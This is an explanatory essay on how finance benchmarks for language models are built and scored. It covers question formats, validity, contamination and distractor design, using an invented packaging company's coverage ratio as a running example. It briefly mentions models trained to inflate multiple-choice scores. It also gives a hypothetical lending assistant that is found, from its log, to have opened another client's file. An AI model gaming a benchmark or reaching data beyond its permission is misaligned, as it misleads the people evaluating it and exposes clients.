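# Multiple-choice and open-ended tests of language models in finance

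## The kinds of question and how each is marked

A language model is a computer program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to continue whatever text it receives. If it receives a question, the continuation is an answer. ChatGPT and Claude are the best-known products of this kind. Banks, investment firms and software companies use language models to read company reports, do calculations and draft documents, and they want to know how well a model does this work before they rely on it. The usual way to find out is a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Anyone can run the same benchmark on several models to compare them.

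A fixed set of questions makes the comparison fair, since every model is tested on the same ones, but those questions may end up in a later model's training data. Researchers call this contamination, and a contaminated model can score well by repeating an answer from that data. Exam questions seem especially exposed. The benchmark in *Financial Knowledge Large Language Model* (Yang, Xu and Qi, 2024) includes accountancy questions from a Chinese exam website and questions for the three-level Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) exams from various third parties. A company training a model could easily have collected text from the same places.

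### Selecting or producing, key or judgement

Finance benchmarks differ both in how the model answers and in how the answer is marked, though people often divide them simply into multiple-choice and open-ended tests. The model either selects its answer from a list or produces its own. The marker then either compares the answer with a key that the test writer fixed in advance or judges how good it is. Both differences affect validity, meaning how far the evidence supports the conclusion that someone draws from a score.

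A multiple-choice question fixes both the form of the answer and how it is marked, which is probably why people confuse the two. The model selects one answer from a list that also contains wrong answers, called distractors, and a few lines of code compare its letter with the key. Yang and colleagues print a typical example from CFA Level I about the "waterfall", the rule by which a private investment fund shares out its profits. The candidate must say how an American waterfall pays performance fees and whom that favours. Option A is deal by deal, favouring the investors; option B is across the whole fund, favouring the investors; option C is deal by deal, favouring the fund's manager. The correct answer is C because the manager gets paid sooner. But only C mentions the manager, so a candidate who remembers who gains can pick it without remembering when the fees are paid.

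Some of the accountancy questions in the same benchmark have several right options, and the model has to find all of them. Its answers are still marked against a fixed key.

A question with no answer options can still have one right answer, such as a company's profit margin. Educational testers call questions without options "constructed-response" items, which NCME's *Assessment Glossary*, from the US National Council on Measurement in Education, defines as those for which test takers create their own answer. They include short-answer items, which need a few words or a number, and items that need several sentences or a whole proof. Livingston's *Constructed-Response Test Questions*, a 2009 guide from the testing organisation ETS, describes a range from writing a single word to designing a laboratory experiment. Knowing that a model wrote its own answer is therefore not enough to tell how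 the answer was marked.

Comparing a produced answer with a key can take some work. "1.25", "1.25x" and "one and a quarter times" are the same answer to a question about a ratio, but a program that compares characters would reject two of them. ETS had software for this by 2009. One program tested whether a candidate's formula was algebraically equivalent to the correct one, and another searched a reply for particular statements or for different wordings with the same meaning. A language model can now do the same job, which is called answer matching. This is still fixed-key scoring, because the right answer existed before the reply.

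An open-ended task has too many acceptable answers to list in a key, so markers use a rubric, a written list of criteria with points attached. The marker may be a human expert or a model judge, which is a language model that marks another model's answers. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a joint body of nine countries and the European Union, uses the same three groups: multiple-choice evaluations, question-answer pairs with set answers, and open-ended evaluations. The network recommends model judges for answers that a program cannot check, and tells testers to compare the judge's marks with human marks on a representative sample. Multiple-choice answers are rarely marked by a judge, because a letter contains no wording or reasoning to assess.

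The CFA Level III exam has 11 multiple-choice sets and 11 essay sets, each worth 12 points and based on a short case description. Machines grade the multiple-choice sets and people who already hold the CFA qualification grade the essays, according to CFA Institute's *Where Theory Meets Practice*.

The boundaries between these groups are not sharp. *Toward a Framework for Constructed-Response Items* (Bennett, Ward and colleagues, 1990) places question types on a continuum from multiple choice to live performance, according to how tightly each type constrains the answer. The method of marking does not always follow that continuum. In one task from *FrontierFinance* (Zhang, Koyluoglu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of investment research, the model must give the number of people that US Steel employs. This is about as constrained as a written answer can be, yet it is marked with a rubric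 of seven yes-or-no criteria. A much less constrained task, which involves searching through large biotechnology companies and then analysing the leading one, has 300 criteria. Three model judges from different companies vote on each criterion, and the majority decides. About three quarters of the benchmark's 11,543 criteria concern plain facts. A long research answer in this benchmark is therefore marked largely through many small checks, similar to those made against an answer key, and most of the judgement lies in the experts' choice of criteria.

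### One company, four questions

The differences are easier to see with the subject held still. Marlow Cartons is an invented maker of cardboard packaging. Its figures, in millions of dollars, are these:

| | Last year | This year |
|---|---|---|
| EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation) | 44 | 40 |
| Depreciation | 16 | 16 |
| Interest | 8 | 8 |
| Tax | 5 | 4 |
| Capital expenditure (spending on buildings and machines) | 7 | 11 |
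| Loan repayments | 12 | 12 |

Marlow's bank watches a ratio called debt service coverage. Lenders define it in several ways, but here it is EBITDA less tax and capital expenditure, divided by the year's interest and loan repayments. The loan contract requires a ratio of at least 1.20.

**Three options.** What was Marlow's debt service coverage this year: (A) 1.25, (B) 2.00 or (C) 3.00? The cash available is 40 − 4 − 11 = 25 and the payments due are 8 + 12 = 20, so the ratio is 25 ÷ 20 = 1.25 and the answer is A. Each wrong option comes from a real mistake. Someone who forgets to subtract tax and capital expenditure gets 40 ÷ 20 = 2.00. Someone who confuses the ratio with interest cover, which is operating profit divided by interest, gets 24 ÷ 8 = 3.00.

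A model can choose A without doing any of this. A blind guess is right one time in three, and 1.25 is also the option nearest to the 1.20 in the contract. The list can also reveal a mistake. A model that used last year's column would get 1.60, which is not among the options, so it would have reason to try again. Livingston notes that human candidates who can choose the right answer from a list may be unable to supply it without one. He adds that wrong options closer to the truth do not solve this problem and can mislead people who knew the answer.

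The same question can ask the model to **compute a number**, with the definition of the ratio included and the options removed. The correct answer is 1.25. The model has to take the right five figures from the right column and combine them in the right order, and it is very unlikely to guess the answer. The question has to include the definition because another lender's formula would give a different number.

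A model could get this right every time by following the formula. The reply "1.25" is no evidence that the model could explain to a banker why the ratio fell or whether the fall is a problem.

**A short explanation.** Coverage fell from 1.60 to 1.25. Explain why in one paragraph, and say what the bank should make of it. Here the marker needs a rubric, which might award five points:

- one point for seeing that the cash available fell from 32 to 25 while the payments due stayed at 20;
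- two points for tracing the fall to EBITDA, down 4, and capital expenditure, up 4, with a tax bill lower by 1 offsetting a little of it (one point if the answer gives only one of the two main causes);
- one point for noting how little room is left above the minimum of 1.20, about $1 million of cash;
- one point for saying that the table cannot settle whether the extra capital expenditure will recur, and that next year's ratio depends on it.

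Two markers would rarely disagree about the first point, but they might well disagree about the last if an answer said vaguely that "investment levels should be monitored". An answer could earn full marks whether it started with the weaker earnings or with the spending.

A model that does well on this kind of question can analyze a change that somebody else has already noticed. The question identifies the ratio and supplies both values, and the model does not have to find the problem or commit to a financial decision.

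**A one-page credit memo.** Marlow wants to borrow another $20 million for a new production line, repaid in equal parts over five years at 8% interest. Should the bank lend? Financial Edge Training's *Controlling Credit Risk* (2022) defines a credit memo as the internal document a bank needs to approve or renew a loan. It goes to a loan committee and sets out the terms, the analysis of the business, the borrower's capacity to repay, any mitigating factors and a risk rating.

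The memo involves some arithmetic that the task instructions don't explicitly mention. In its first year, the new loan adds $4 million of repayments and $1.6 million of interest, raising the payments due to $25.6 million. The extra interest reduces the tax bill by $0.4 million, which raises the cash available to $25.4 million. Coverage, the ratio of cash available to payments due, is therefore 0.99. Unless the new line earns money immediately, Marlow would break its contract and fall slightly short of its payments. To get back to 1.20, it would need roughly $7 million more EBITDA a year, an increase of nearly 18%, when its earnings have just fallen by 9%.

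Judging whether that is believable takes more than the table. NCUA's *Financial Analysis and Credit Approval Document*, guidance from the regulator of US credit unions, requires a lender to understand the borrower's operations and identify their risks, as well as its capacity to repay. A good memo on Marlow would therefore list what the bank still has to find out, starting with who will buy the extra cartons. One sound memo might recommend refusing the loan, while another might recommend lending half the money now and the rest against signed orders, with the bank relaxing the 1.20 minimum for a year. Zhang and colleagues admit that in their own benchmark two analysts can give different and equally valid answers, and the one whose answer overlaps more with the rubric may get the higher mark.

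The four versions are not strictly ordered, because a model can do well on the memo without getting the calculation right. It might write a fluent, well-organised memo that rests on an incorrect coverage ratio of 2.00, and a marker without a criterion for that number could miss the error. A model can also get the calculation right and still write a poor memo.

Marlow's figures came ready in a table, but analysts seldom get figures that way. If the model gets only a company's name and has to find the accounts, read them and build the calculation, the test is for an agent, which is a language model that works through many steps using tools such as search, code or spreadsheets.

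Finance tests have moved roughly from selected answers to long written work, with much overlap between stages. In early tests, such as the FLUE suite, the model classified pieces of financial text, for instance as positive or negative in tone, and its labels were marked against a fixed key. Other tests used professional exam questions, as FinEval did with China's financial qualifications. Questions on company filings also appeared, and these required the model to find and combine figures in a document rather than recall knowledge. FinQA and TAT-QA (both 2021) required calculations from reports, and FinanceBench (2023) used questions about the filings of public companies. In later agent tests, such as the Finance Agent Benchmark (2025), the model has to search for the filings and other evidence. The newest tests use long analyst tasks, such as those in FrontierFinance, where the model must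 produce a research report that is marked against criteria written by experts.

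## Deciding what the score is meant to show

A bank considering a model that scored 82% on a finance benchmark could conclude that the model knows the material in the questions, that it would do similar calculations correctly on a client's accounts, that it can write a decent credit memo, or that loan officers can start using it next month. The score is good evidence for some of these conclusions and hardly any evidence for others. Test builders have to decide which conclusion they want the score to support before they write the questions, and readers of a published score have to work out which conclusions it supports.

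### One score, several conclusions

Most educational testers now treat validity as a property of the conclusion drawn from a score, so the same test can be good evidence for one conclusion and poor evidence for another. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl wrote in 1955 that "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, quote the line to AI researchers, who often discuss whether a benchmark is valid without naming a conclusion. Samuel Messick, a psychologist at ETS, gave the idea its best-known form in 1989, when he extended validity to cover the actions people take because of a score as well as the conclusions they draw from it.

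Some theorists disagree. Denny Borsboom and two colleagues argued in 2004 that a test is valid if the ability it is meant to measure exists and differences in that ability cause the differences in scores. On this view, validity is a property of the test, regardless of how people use the results. Under either definition, a bank still has to ask what else could affect the scores and whether the ability is the one it needs.

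Michael Kane, a measurement researcher, made Messick's idea easier to apply by describing the path from an answer to a decision as a chain of inferences, each of which needs its own support. For example, the 82% could come from 164 right answers to 200 questions about company credit.

The chain starts with scoring, which turns the replies into marks. Scoring goes wrong if the answer key contains a mistake or the matching program rejects a right answer. Generalisation is the step from these 200 questions to all questions of the same kind. If the 200 are a random sample, the 95% margin of error on a score of 82% is 1.96 × √(0.82 × 0.18 ÷ 200), or about 5 percentage points either way, so a rival model with 79% may be just as good. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that only 16% used uncertainty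 estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

Extrapolation means inferring from performance on test questions how well a model will do real work, such as analysing a borrower whose accounts arrive late and incomplete. The last step is to decide whether the score is good enough for a particular use. A bank might accept a score of 82% for a tool whose drafts a banker rewrites, but not for one that writes to customers directly.

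Evidence for one link does not support the others. With another 2,000 ratio questions, the margin of error would shrink to less than 2 points, but the bank would learn nothing more about how well the model handles credit memos. A test of 20 real memos would be much closer to the bank's work. But if each memo simply passes or fails, the margin of error grows to roughly 17 points, and the markers may disagree about which memos should pass. Multiple-choice tests tend to give strong support for the early links and weak support for extrapolation, while the reverse tends to be true of tests made of real work.

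### Too little of the ability, or something else

Messick also described two ways a test can fail. It can leave out part of the construct, the ability the tester wants to measure, which he called construct underrepresentation. Something unrelated to the construct can also raise or lower the scores, which he called construct-irrelevant variance.

A credit test made entirely of ratio calculations is incomplete, because a candidate could score 100% without being able to choose which ratios matter for a particular borrower or notice what the accounts leave out.

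The CFA question about performance fees in the previous section has the other fault, because its options help reveal the answer. Irrelevant influences can also lower scores. About 21% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed require a structured output such as JSON, and a model that knows the answer can still get the format wrong.

The way a test prompts models can change how they rank. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared some of their rankings with those from HELM, an earlier benchmark study from Stanford. On ten shared benchmarks the rankings agreed well, with an average correlation of 0.74, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. On four others, where the model wrote its own answer and a program looked for an exact match, the correlation was 0.25. This is probably largely because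 HELM showed the models a few sample answers first and Desai and colleagues did not, so the models laid out their answers differently. Only three models appeared in both studies, so these figures are rough.

Fixing one fault can cause the other. Removing the options from the Marlow ratio question removes the clues they give, but a strict matching program may then reject a correct answer because of how it is written.

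One way to check a benchmark for irrelevant influences is to see which other tests rank models similarly. Desai and colleagues did this for BBQ, a benchmark of social bias. A typical question asks which of two people is strong but gives no information about it, so the right answer is that nobody can tell. Rankings of models by BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with those on other bias benchmarks. A model might get such a question wrong because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. If a benchmark of "financial judgement" ranked models much as a mathematics test does, the same check would reveal it.

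### The charge against fixed answers

The best-known complaint of this kind in finance comes from the makers of a rival test. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *UCFE*, introduce the User-Centric Financial Expertise benchmark, in which models hold conversations with a simulated client. (This is a different team from the Yang, Xu and Qi of the previous section.) They say that the benchmarks before theirs have a limited ability to assess generative capability, meaning the ability to compose an answer. Their argument, written out in steps, is this:

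1. Most finance benchmarks use multiple-choice questions or tasks with one specific answer.
2. Such tests do not require the model to produce an answer of its own.
3. Real financial work does require it.
4. So these tests limit what anyone can learn about a model's generative ability.

Most finance benchmarks used options or fixed answers when Yang, Zhang and colleagues' paper appeared. They point to several collections of exam-style questions and to FLARE, a 2023 suite with five tasks: judging the tone of a text, classifying headlines, picking out names, answering questions and predicting whether a share price will rise or fall. The wider field was already more mixed. Among Bean and colleagues' 445 benchmarks, which cover all subjects and end in 2024, 46% used free responses for at least some tasks and 40% used multiple choice. But 81% marked at least some answers by exact match, and only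 17% used a model judge, so researchers often asked models to write and then marked only the part they could check against an answer key.

By the end of 2026 there are several long-form finance tests, including FrontierFinance, so a bank that wants an open-ended test no longer has to build one from nothing. But Payzun, Demirtaş and colleagues at Prometeia, an Italian financial consultancy and software company, object in *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (2026) that FinBen, a broad suite of financial tasks from 2024, and FinanceBench still turn financial work into fixed items with reference answers. Such tests probably still outnumber open-ended ones because old benchmarks stay in use, but Bean and colleagues' count is not enough to confirm this, since it isn't specific to finance and stops too early.

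The weakest step in the argument is the premise that such tests avoid asking the model to produce anything. Yang, Zhang and colleagues never quite state this premise, but their argument needs it, and it treats multiple-choice questions and questions with "specific answers" as one group. A model that calculates Marlow's coverage ratio without options has to produce 1.25 from five figures. Even with options, a model may write out the whole calculation before it picks a letter, though the marker gives no credit for the working. The premise does hold if "produce an answer" means composing one, which includes deciding what to mention, what to leave out and how confident to sound, because an answer key cannot cover those decisions.

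A lot of finance work involves several rounds of conversation. In the survey behind UCFE, 660 of 804 respondents, including all 83 financial professionals, said that financial tasks of this kind were important, though the survey did not ask how much of their work takes this form. Payzun and colleagues report that banks already use language models to extract information for lending, as well as to write summaries and answer customers. If a lender wants a system to pull the interest rate and repayment date out of thousands of loan contracts, each contract has a right answer, and a fixed answer key is the most direct test available.

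A multiple-choice test doesn't let anyone observe a model's writing. That alone doesn't show that the scores are a poor guide to written work, though readers may well take it that way. Whether a multiple-choice score is a good proxy for the quality of a memo depends on how closely the two are correlated, which has to be measured.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues also worry more broadly that benchmarks concentrate on accuracy and neglect business rules, legal duties and the way people work with an AI system. Changing the question format would not solve this problem. For example, an essay marked with a rubric is no better than a multiple-choice question at showing whether a loan officer trusts the system too much.

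### When people take both kinds of test

Educational testers have compared the two formats for decades because multiple-choice tests are much cheaper to mark. In a 2003 review, Michael Rodriguez found 67 studies, 29 of which reported usable figures. These gave 56 correlations between candidates' scores in the two formats.

Luck and marking errors make the correlation between two tests lower than the correlation between the abilities they measure, so Rodriguez corrected for this. The usual method divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities. Reliability runs from 0 to 1 and measures how consistently a test ranks the same people. If two tests correlate at 0.65 and have reliabilities of 0.81 and 0.64, the corrected correlation is 0.65 ÷ √(0.81 × 0.64), or about 0.90.

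The corrected correlations varied a great deal, and the wording of the questions explained much of the variation. When both formats used the same question text, with and without options, the average correlation was close to 1, meaning that people who did well in one format nearly always did well in the other. The average was lower when the questions differed, particularly when the written part was an essay.

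Individual studies mostly agree that question format has little effect. Traub and Fisher (1977), in *On the equivalence of constructed-response and multiple-choice tests*, gave 199 eighth-grade pupils the same mathematics and verbal questions in three formats. They found little sign of a format effect in mathematics and a weak one in the verbal questions. Ward (1981), in *A Comparison of Free-Response and Multiple-Choice Forms of Verbal Aptitude Tests GREB*, found that format made no difference to the pattern of correlations for two of the three kinds of verbal question tested, sentence completion and antonyms.

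Schult and Sparfeldt (2016) used data from two large international school tests to compare how closely scores in each format tracked school grades. Among the German pupils, scores in both formats correlated with grades at about 0.5, and the correlations differed by 0.01 in reading and 0.02 in mathematics. Schult and Sparfeldt concluded that test makers might as well choose between the formats on other grounds, such as cost.

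This result is a problem for the stronger version of the UCFE argument, because if the two formats rank people almost identically, a cheap test with options can replace an expensive one without them. But the result is strongest for questions with identical wording, which matter least to the argument. Marlow's coverage ratio question has the same wording with and without options. The ratio question and the credit memo are worded differently, and Rodriguez's figures for essays suggest that scores on those two would agree less well.

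Correlations also measure the order of scores, not their level. *Finding Relationships Between Multiple-Choice Math Tests and Their Stem-Equivalent Constructed Responses* (Chaoui, 2011) found that pupils' scores on matched mathematics questions correlated across the formats, but the average scores differed significantly. A bank usually cares about the level. If every model scores 20 points lower without the answer options, the ranking stays the same, but the best model may not be good enough.

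Norman Frederiksen made the classic case against relying on multiple choice earlier, in *The Real Test Bias* (1981), an ETS report that he followed with an article in *American Psychologist* in 1984. He accepted that format matters little in tests of basic skills but held that it matters for complex tasks that involve problem solving. His main concern was schools. Multiple-choice tests were so economical that they had "virtually driven out" tests with written answers, and schools under pressure to raise their scores would neglect whatever the tests did not measure. He thought this favoured using stored knowledge over reasoning about unfamiliar problems.

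Rodriguez and Frederiksen conflict less than they seem to. Rodriguez's correlations describe candidates at the time they took the tests, while Frederiksen described what happens after teachers know which test counts. A correlation can be high in the year a school adopts a test and fall as the school learns to prepare pupils for it.

### Why models might be different

When people's scores in the two formats correlate, it is because of how people learn. Someone who spends a year studying credit analysis gets better at choosing and writing answers, since the same understanding helps with both. This need not hold for a language model, because a developer can train it on huge numbers of multiple-choice exam questions and raise that score with little effect on the other. Developers have a motive to do this because customers compare models by their benchmark scores. Bean and colleagues point out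 that even if every developer acts in good faith, new techniques gradually come to suit a popular benchmark in particular. Frederiksen made the same argument about teachers.

Another difference is contamination. A model may have seen the test questions during training, whereas a human candidate has rarely seen the exam beforehand. Bean and colleagues found that 38% of benchmarks reused material from earlier benchmarks or human exams, which makes contamination more likely.

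Exam writers also take for granted some abilities that all their candidates share. They don't need to repeat a question in different phrasings for people, but models can change their answer when the phrasing changes. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. The competition's writers choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a good score does not predict how well a model handles awkward numbers. An accountancy exam with profits in round thousands could mislead in the same way.

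Finally, human studies cover candidates from weak to strong, while a bank normally chooses among a few strong models. Two tests can agree very well about which models are good and which are bad and still rank the best five differently.

Desai and colleagues have the most direct evidence on whether a benchmark's format or its subject better predicts how it ranks models. Among their benchmarks of reasoning, reading comprehension and refusal of harmful requests, sharing a scoring format (multiple choice, written answers with exact matching, or written answers with a model judge) predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as testing the same thing, with coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138. When they divided the benchmarks only by whether a model judge scored them, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and testing the same thing no longer helped predict similar rankings. One multiple-choice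 refusal benchmark ranked models more like other multiple-choice tests than like the other refusal tests.

Format matters a lot for models. The benchmarks graded by a model judge stood apart, while multiple-choice benchmarks and those with written answers and a fixed key did not separate cleanly. This fits the human finding for short questions, and it suggests that whether answers are graded by a key or a judge matters more than whether they are chosen from a list or written out. The important boundary is therefore not quite where the UCFE argument puts it.

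The larger differences between models on judged tests do not establish that these tests measure something valuable that the others miss. Some of the extra difference could be error caused by the judge, for example if it gives higher marks to long answers or a certain style. The benchmarks also contained different questions, and this part of the study did not cover finance. A cleaner experiment would give the same models the same finance questions in both formats and have human experts mark the written answers alongside the model judge.

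Some of the study's other results support worrying less about format. Model rankings on knowledge benchmarks agreed with rankings on reasoning benchmarks about as closely as rankings within each type agreed, so a model that is good at one sort of test is usually good at others. A multiple-choice score is therefore a reasonable first guide to which models are worth a closer look. The results also mean that a benchmark's name is weak evidence that it measures a separate ability.

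### Four claims and the evidence for each

Salaudeen and colleagues use GPQA, a set of very hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, to show that stronger claims about a model need more evidence. Someone who claims only that a model can answer such questions needs to show that the questions cover those subjects properly and that the result would hold for other questions and settings. Claiming that the model can answer scientific questions in general also requires evidence that GPQA scores predict performance on other tests, such as real graduate exams. The claim that the model can reason is even harder to support, because nobody can observe reasoning directly. It needs evidence that GPQA scores agree with other measures of reasoning and do not just reflect how much the model has memorised.

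In finance the claims that people most often want to make are these four:

| Claim | Test that bears on it most directly | Evidence needed besides the score |
|---|---|---|
| The model knows the curriculum | Questions with a fixed key, with or without options | Coverage of every topic in the syllabus; an allowance for guessing; checks for contamination |
| It computes correctly | Short-answer questions on realistic accounts | Similar results with new figures, new wording and untidy tables |
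| It writes a sound analysis | Open-ended tasks with a rubric | Experts who agree on the marks; a separate check of the numbers; enough varied tasks |
| It is fit to deploy | Trials of the whole system on the institution's own cases | Evidence about data, design, controls and technology; new tests after every major change |

The claim about the curriculum is the easiest to support, and a multiple-choice test works well for it. The main risk is that the average score hides a weak topic. If a tenth of the questions are about bonds, a model could get every one of them wrong and still score 90%, so the builder should report results by topic.

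Changing the figures is the most useful check of a model's calculation. A model that calculates Marlow's ratio correctly when EBITDA is 40 should also do so when EBITDA is 43.7 and the table lists the years in the opposite order. If it fails, it may have got the first answer from memory or because the numbers were easy to work with.

A sound analysis is harder to define, since "sound" is partly a matter of professional opinion. The builder has to define the word before writing a rubric. For a credit memo, it might mean correct figures, the right risks and a recommendation that follows from them. Bean and colleagues found that 78% of benchmarks define what they measure, but that nearly half of those definitions are of contested ideas. If the definition is vague, nobody can tell whether a high mark for a polished memo with wrong figures is a marking error.

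Saying that a model is fit to deploy is a different kind of claim, because a bank always deploys a model as part of a larger system. The system searches the bank's documents, passes some of them to the model, perhaps lets the model use other software, and sends the result to a person. Payzun and colleagues argue that such a system should never be approved on benchmark performance alone. Public benchmarks do not contain the bank's own documents, products or rules, and they usually test the model without the rest of the system.

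One proposal is for a bank to collect evidence under five headings: the data, the system's design, its performance, its governance, and the technology it runs on. The bank then uses all of it to decide whether to approve the system, approve it with conditions or reject it. Riskier systems need more evidence, so a tool that helps to decide who gets a loan needs more than one that helps staff search internal policies.

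When judging performance, the bank should inspect more than the final answer. Suppose a lending assistant drafts the Marlow memo and correctly reports that coverage would fall to 0.99. An inspector who read only the memo would be satisfied, but might find from the retrieved documents that the system took the 1.20 minimum from an expired contract and was right only because the new contract has the same minimum. The inspector might also find, in a full log of the system's steps, that it opened another client's file. If the memo had been wrong, the bank could run the task again with the correct documents supplied by hand. If the error disappeared, it came from the search, and a better model would not have helped.

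Approval also needs renewing when a supplier replaces a model with a newer one, because benchmark scores may go up while the system becomes slower, refuses different requests or uses its tools less reliably. Payzun and colleagues want banks to treat each replacement as a controlled change and repeat the tests on cases the system previously handled well, its known failures and the riskiest situations.

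This position paper draws on Prometeia's work validating AI systems for financial institutions. That work gives the company relevant experience, but also an interest in banks doing more validation. The paper gives no figures on how often systems with high benchmark scores fail in a bank, and it sets no pass marks, so a bank still has to decide how much evidence is enough. The central argument doesn't depend on such figures, because a benchmark that gives the model the right document can't show whether the system would have found it.

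Payzun and colleagues still consider benchmarks useful for comparing models and for initial screening. A model that cannot calculate a coverage ratio from a clean table is not worth testing on real loan files, and testers can easily identify such a model with a few hundred questions that have a fixed answer key.

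## Writing and scoring a multiple-choice finance test

Multiple-choice questions suit this kind of screening. Nobody has to judge whether an answer is good, so a program can mark the letters at almost no cost, and anyone who marks them again gets the same score. The questions are also short, so a test can cover many topics. CFinBench, a Chinese benchmark, has 99,100 of them, and marking that many essays would take years of expert time. Stanishevskii, Zmitrovich and colleagues (2026) add in *FINESSE-Bench* that developers can rerun such a test on every intermediate version of a model during training.

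These advantages come from the marking. Writing the questions takes much longer, and choices about how to prompt the model and read its answers can change the score by several points.

### Choosing the syllabus

*FinEval* (Guo, Xia and colleagues, 2025) contains 4,661 multiple-choice questions based on Chinese university courses and professional certificates. They cover 34 subjects, from auditing and tax law to the exam for futures traders. The other items in the 8,351-item benchmark are 1,434 industry tasks such as summarising financial text, 1,640 questions on computer security and 616 tasks for agents.

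*CFinBench* (Nie, Yan and colleagues, 2025) bases its questions on the career of a Chinese finance worker, who studies the subjects, gets a licence, takes a job such as junior accountant or tax consultant, and has to obey the law throughout. These four parts of the test contain 43 categories. The job questions have the same exam format as the others, so a high score on them is still mainly evidence of knowledge rather than practical skill.

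FINESSE-Bench is ordered by difficulty. Three of its eight sets imitate the three levels of the CFA exams, two imitate exams in technical analysis (forecasting prices from charts of past prices), and the other three contain numerical and short-answer questions. All twelve models that Stanishevskii and colleagues compared did worse at Level 3 than at Level 1. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, got 89.8% at Level 1, 91.8% at Level 2 and 82.4% at Level 3. Some of the drop may be due to question length, which averages 348 characters at Level 1 and 3,951 at Level 3.

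Harder questions also separate models better. For 81% of the questions at Levels 2 and 3, between 10% and 90% of the models answered correctly. On TAT-QA, the 2021 benchmark of questions about company reports, only 12% of the questions fell in that range. Another 46% were answered correctly by every model, so those questions can't help a buyer choose between models.

A test built from a list of subjects can still have uneven coverage. Kuang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Scores to Skills*, labelled 101 accounting-related questions from FinEval with the concepts each one tests, using a list of 70 concepts from China's Certified Public Accountant (CPA) exam. The questions covered only 38 of the 70 concepts, and commercial law came up 13 times. For their own test, the researchers planned the coverage first and had three annotators each write one question per concept, for a total of 210.

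| | FinEval | CFinBench | FINESSE-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 8,351, of which 4,661 are multiple-choice finance questions | 99,100 with one right option, several right options, or true/false | 3,993, of which 2,712 are multiple-choice |
| Sources | Mock exams, textbooks, financial websites, experts | Mock exams, books, company reports, news | Public websites, training material, olympiad problems |
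| Marking | Share of letters correct; other methods for the written parts | Weighted average of the three question types | GPT-5.2 compares each reply with the key |
| Highest score reported | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 73.9% on the finance questions | Qwen2.5-72B, 66.0% | Claude Sonnet 4.6, 89.8% at Level 1; GLM-5, 84.0% at Level 3 |

The FinEval and CFinBench scores are from 2024 models and are now out of date. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 87% on the 101 FinEval questions that Kuang and colleagues relabelled.

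### Finding questions that models have not seen

Guo and colleagues adapted their finance questions from mock exams and textbook exercises, and kept only those that three experts agreed on. Nie and colleagues had more than ten people with financial backgrounds check about 125,000 questions over three months, and removed about a fifth. Stanishevskii and colleagues did not fully document where their questions came from, so an outsider can't easily check when a given question first appeared online. Because of these gaps, they restrict the benchmark to non-commercial research and offer to remove disputed material.

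*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) compares a contaminated model to a student who received the complete question set before the exam. The score becomes misleading when the model has memorized the answers to specific test questions. Training on an accounting textbook isn't cheating, because a knowledge test is supposed to reward learning the rules.

Nie and colleagues tried to keep models from answering from memory. They removed questions that closely matched other public benchmarks, reordered the options, and had GPT-4 reword the questions. One question concerns a company that should have nine directors but on 25 April 2015 has only five. The right answer was originally A, that it must call a shareholders' meeting before 25 June. In the reworded version it is D, that it must call one within two months of 25 April. A model that had memorised "A" now gets the question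 wrong unless it applies the two-month rule. Because rewording can accidentally change a question's meaning, the team checked the reworded questions by hand.

Another defence is to keep some answers secret. Nie and colleagues published the answers to their validation questions, about a fifth of the total, and warned that training on those questions would falsely raise scores on them. Bean and colleagues also recommend a held-out set, and they recommend checking whether the source material already appears in common training data.

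New questions are the strongest defence against models having seen a test in training, but only while they stay new. *JFinBench* (2026) uses Japanese certification exams held in 2026, whereas earlier Japanese benchmarks used editions from 2013 to 2023 and undated sample questions. Its questions can be replaced when new exams come out. However, each exam has a limited number of questions and may be harder or easier than the last, so a model's scores in different years are not strictly comparable. *FLAME*, described in *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026), generates questions from finance textbooks instead. A paywall also helps, although *Reasoning Models Ace the CFA Exams* (2025), which used paid mock exams, acknowledges that paraphrases of the questions may have reached public websites.

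None of these defences proves that a model was not trained on a question, but a tester can look for signs that it was. For example, the tester can hide one wrong option and ask the model to supply it. If the model reproduces an arbitrary wrong option word for word, it was probably trained on the question. A sharp drop in score when the wording changes is another sign.

### Writing the wrong options

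Good distractors come from mistakes people really make, as in the Marlow question on debt service coverage. Adding a fourth option of 1.60, the result of using last year's column, would catch one more mistake and cut the chance of a lucky guess from one in three to one in four.

Many test builders take their wrong options from an existing exam and then delete some. Nie and colleagues wanted exactly four options on every question with one right answer, so they dropped questions with fewer and deleted surplus wrong options at random. Random deletion is quick, but it can remove the option that catches a common error and leave an absurd one. It would be better to run the full question on several weak models first and delete the wrong option they choose least often.

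A distractor that nobody chooses doesn't make a question harder. If two of the three distractors in a four-option question are absurd, anyone who rules them out has a 50% chance of guessing correctly. Distractors should also resemble the right answer in length, detail and style, since models can sometimes find the answer from the options alone.

Nie and colleagues also had GPT-4 turn some questions into true-or-false statements, because they had collected too few of those. One original question asked on what basis economists divide government spending into purchases and transfers. The new version states one of the wrong options as fact, and the model must say whether it is true. The true-or-false version is easier to guess, and a model can reject the statement without knowing the right basis.

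### Prompting the model

The simplest prompt, called zero-shot, contains only the question and its options. A few-shot prompt also contains some solved examples. The tester can also ask the model to reason before it answers, which is called chain-of-thought prompting.

On CFinBench, adding three solved examples to the prompt raised the score of Baichuan2-13B from 31.5% to 41.5% but lowered that of Phi3-14B from 44.4% to 41.6%. It also cut GPT-4's lead over XuanYuan2-70B, a Chinese finance model, from about 5 points to less than 0.1. A fair comparison needs the same prompt for every model, and it is safer to report results with two prompts than with one.

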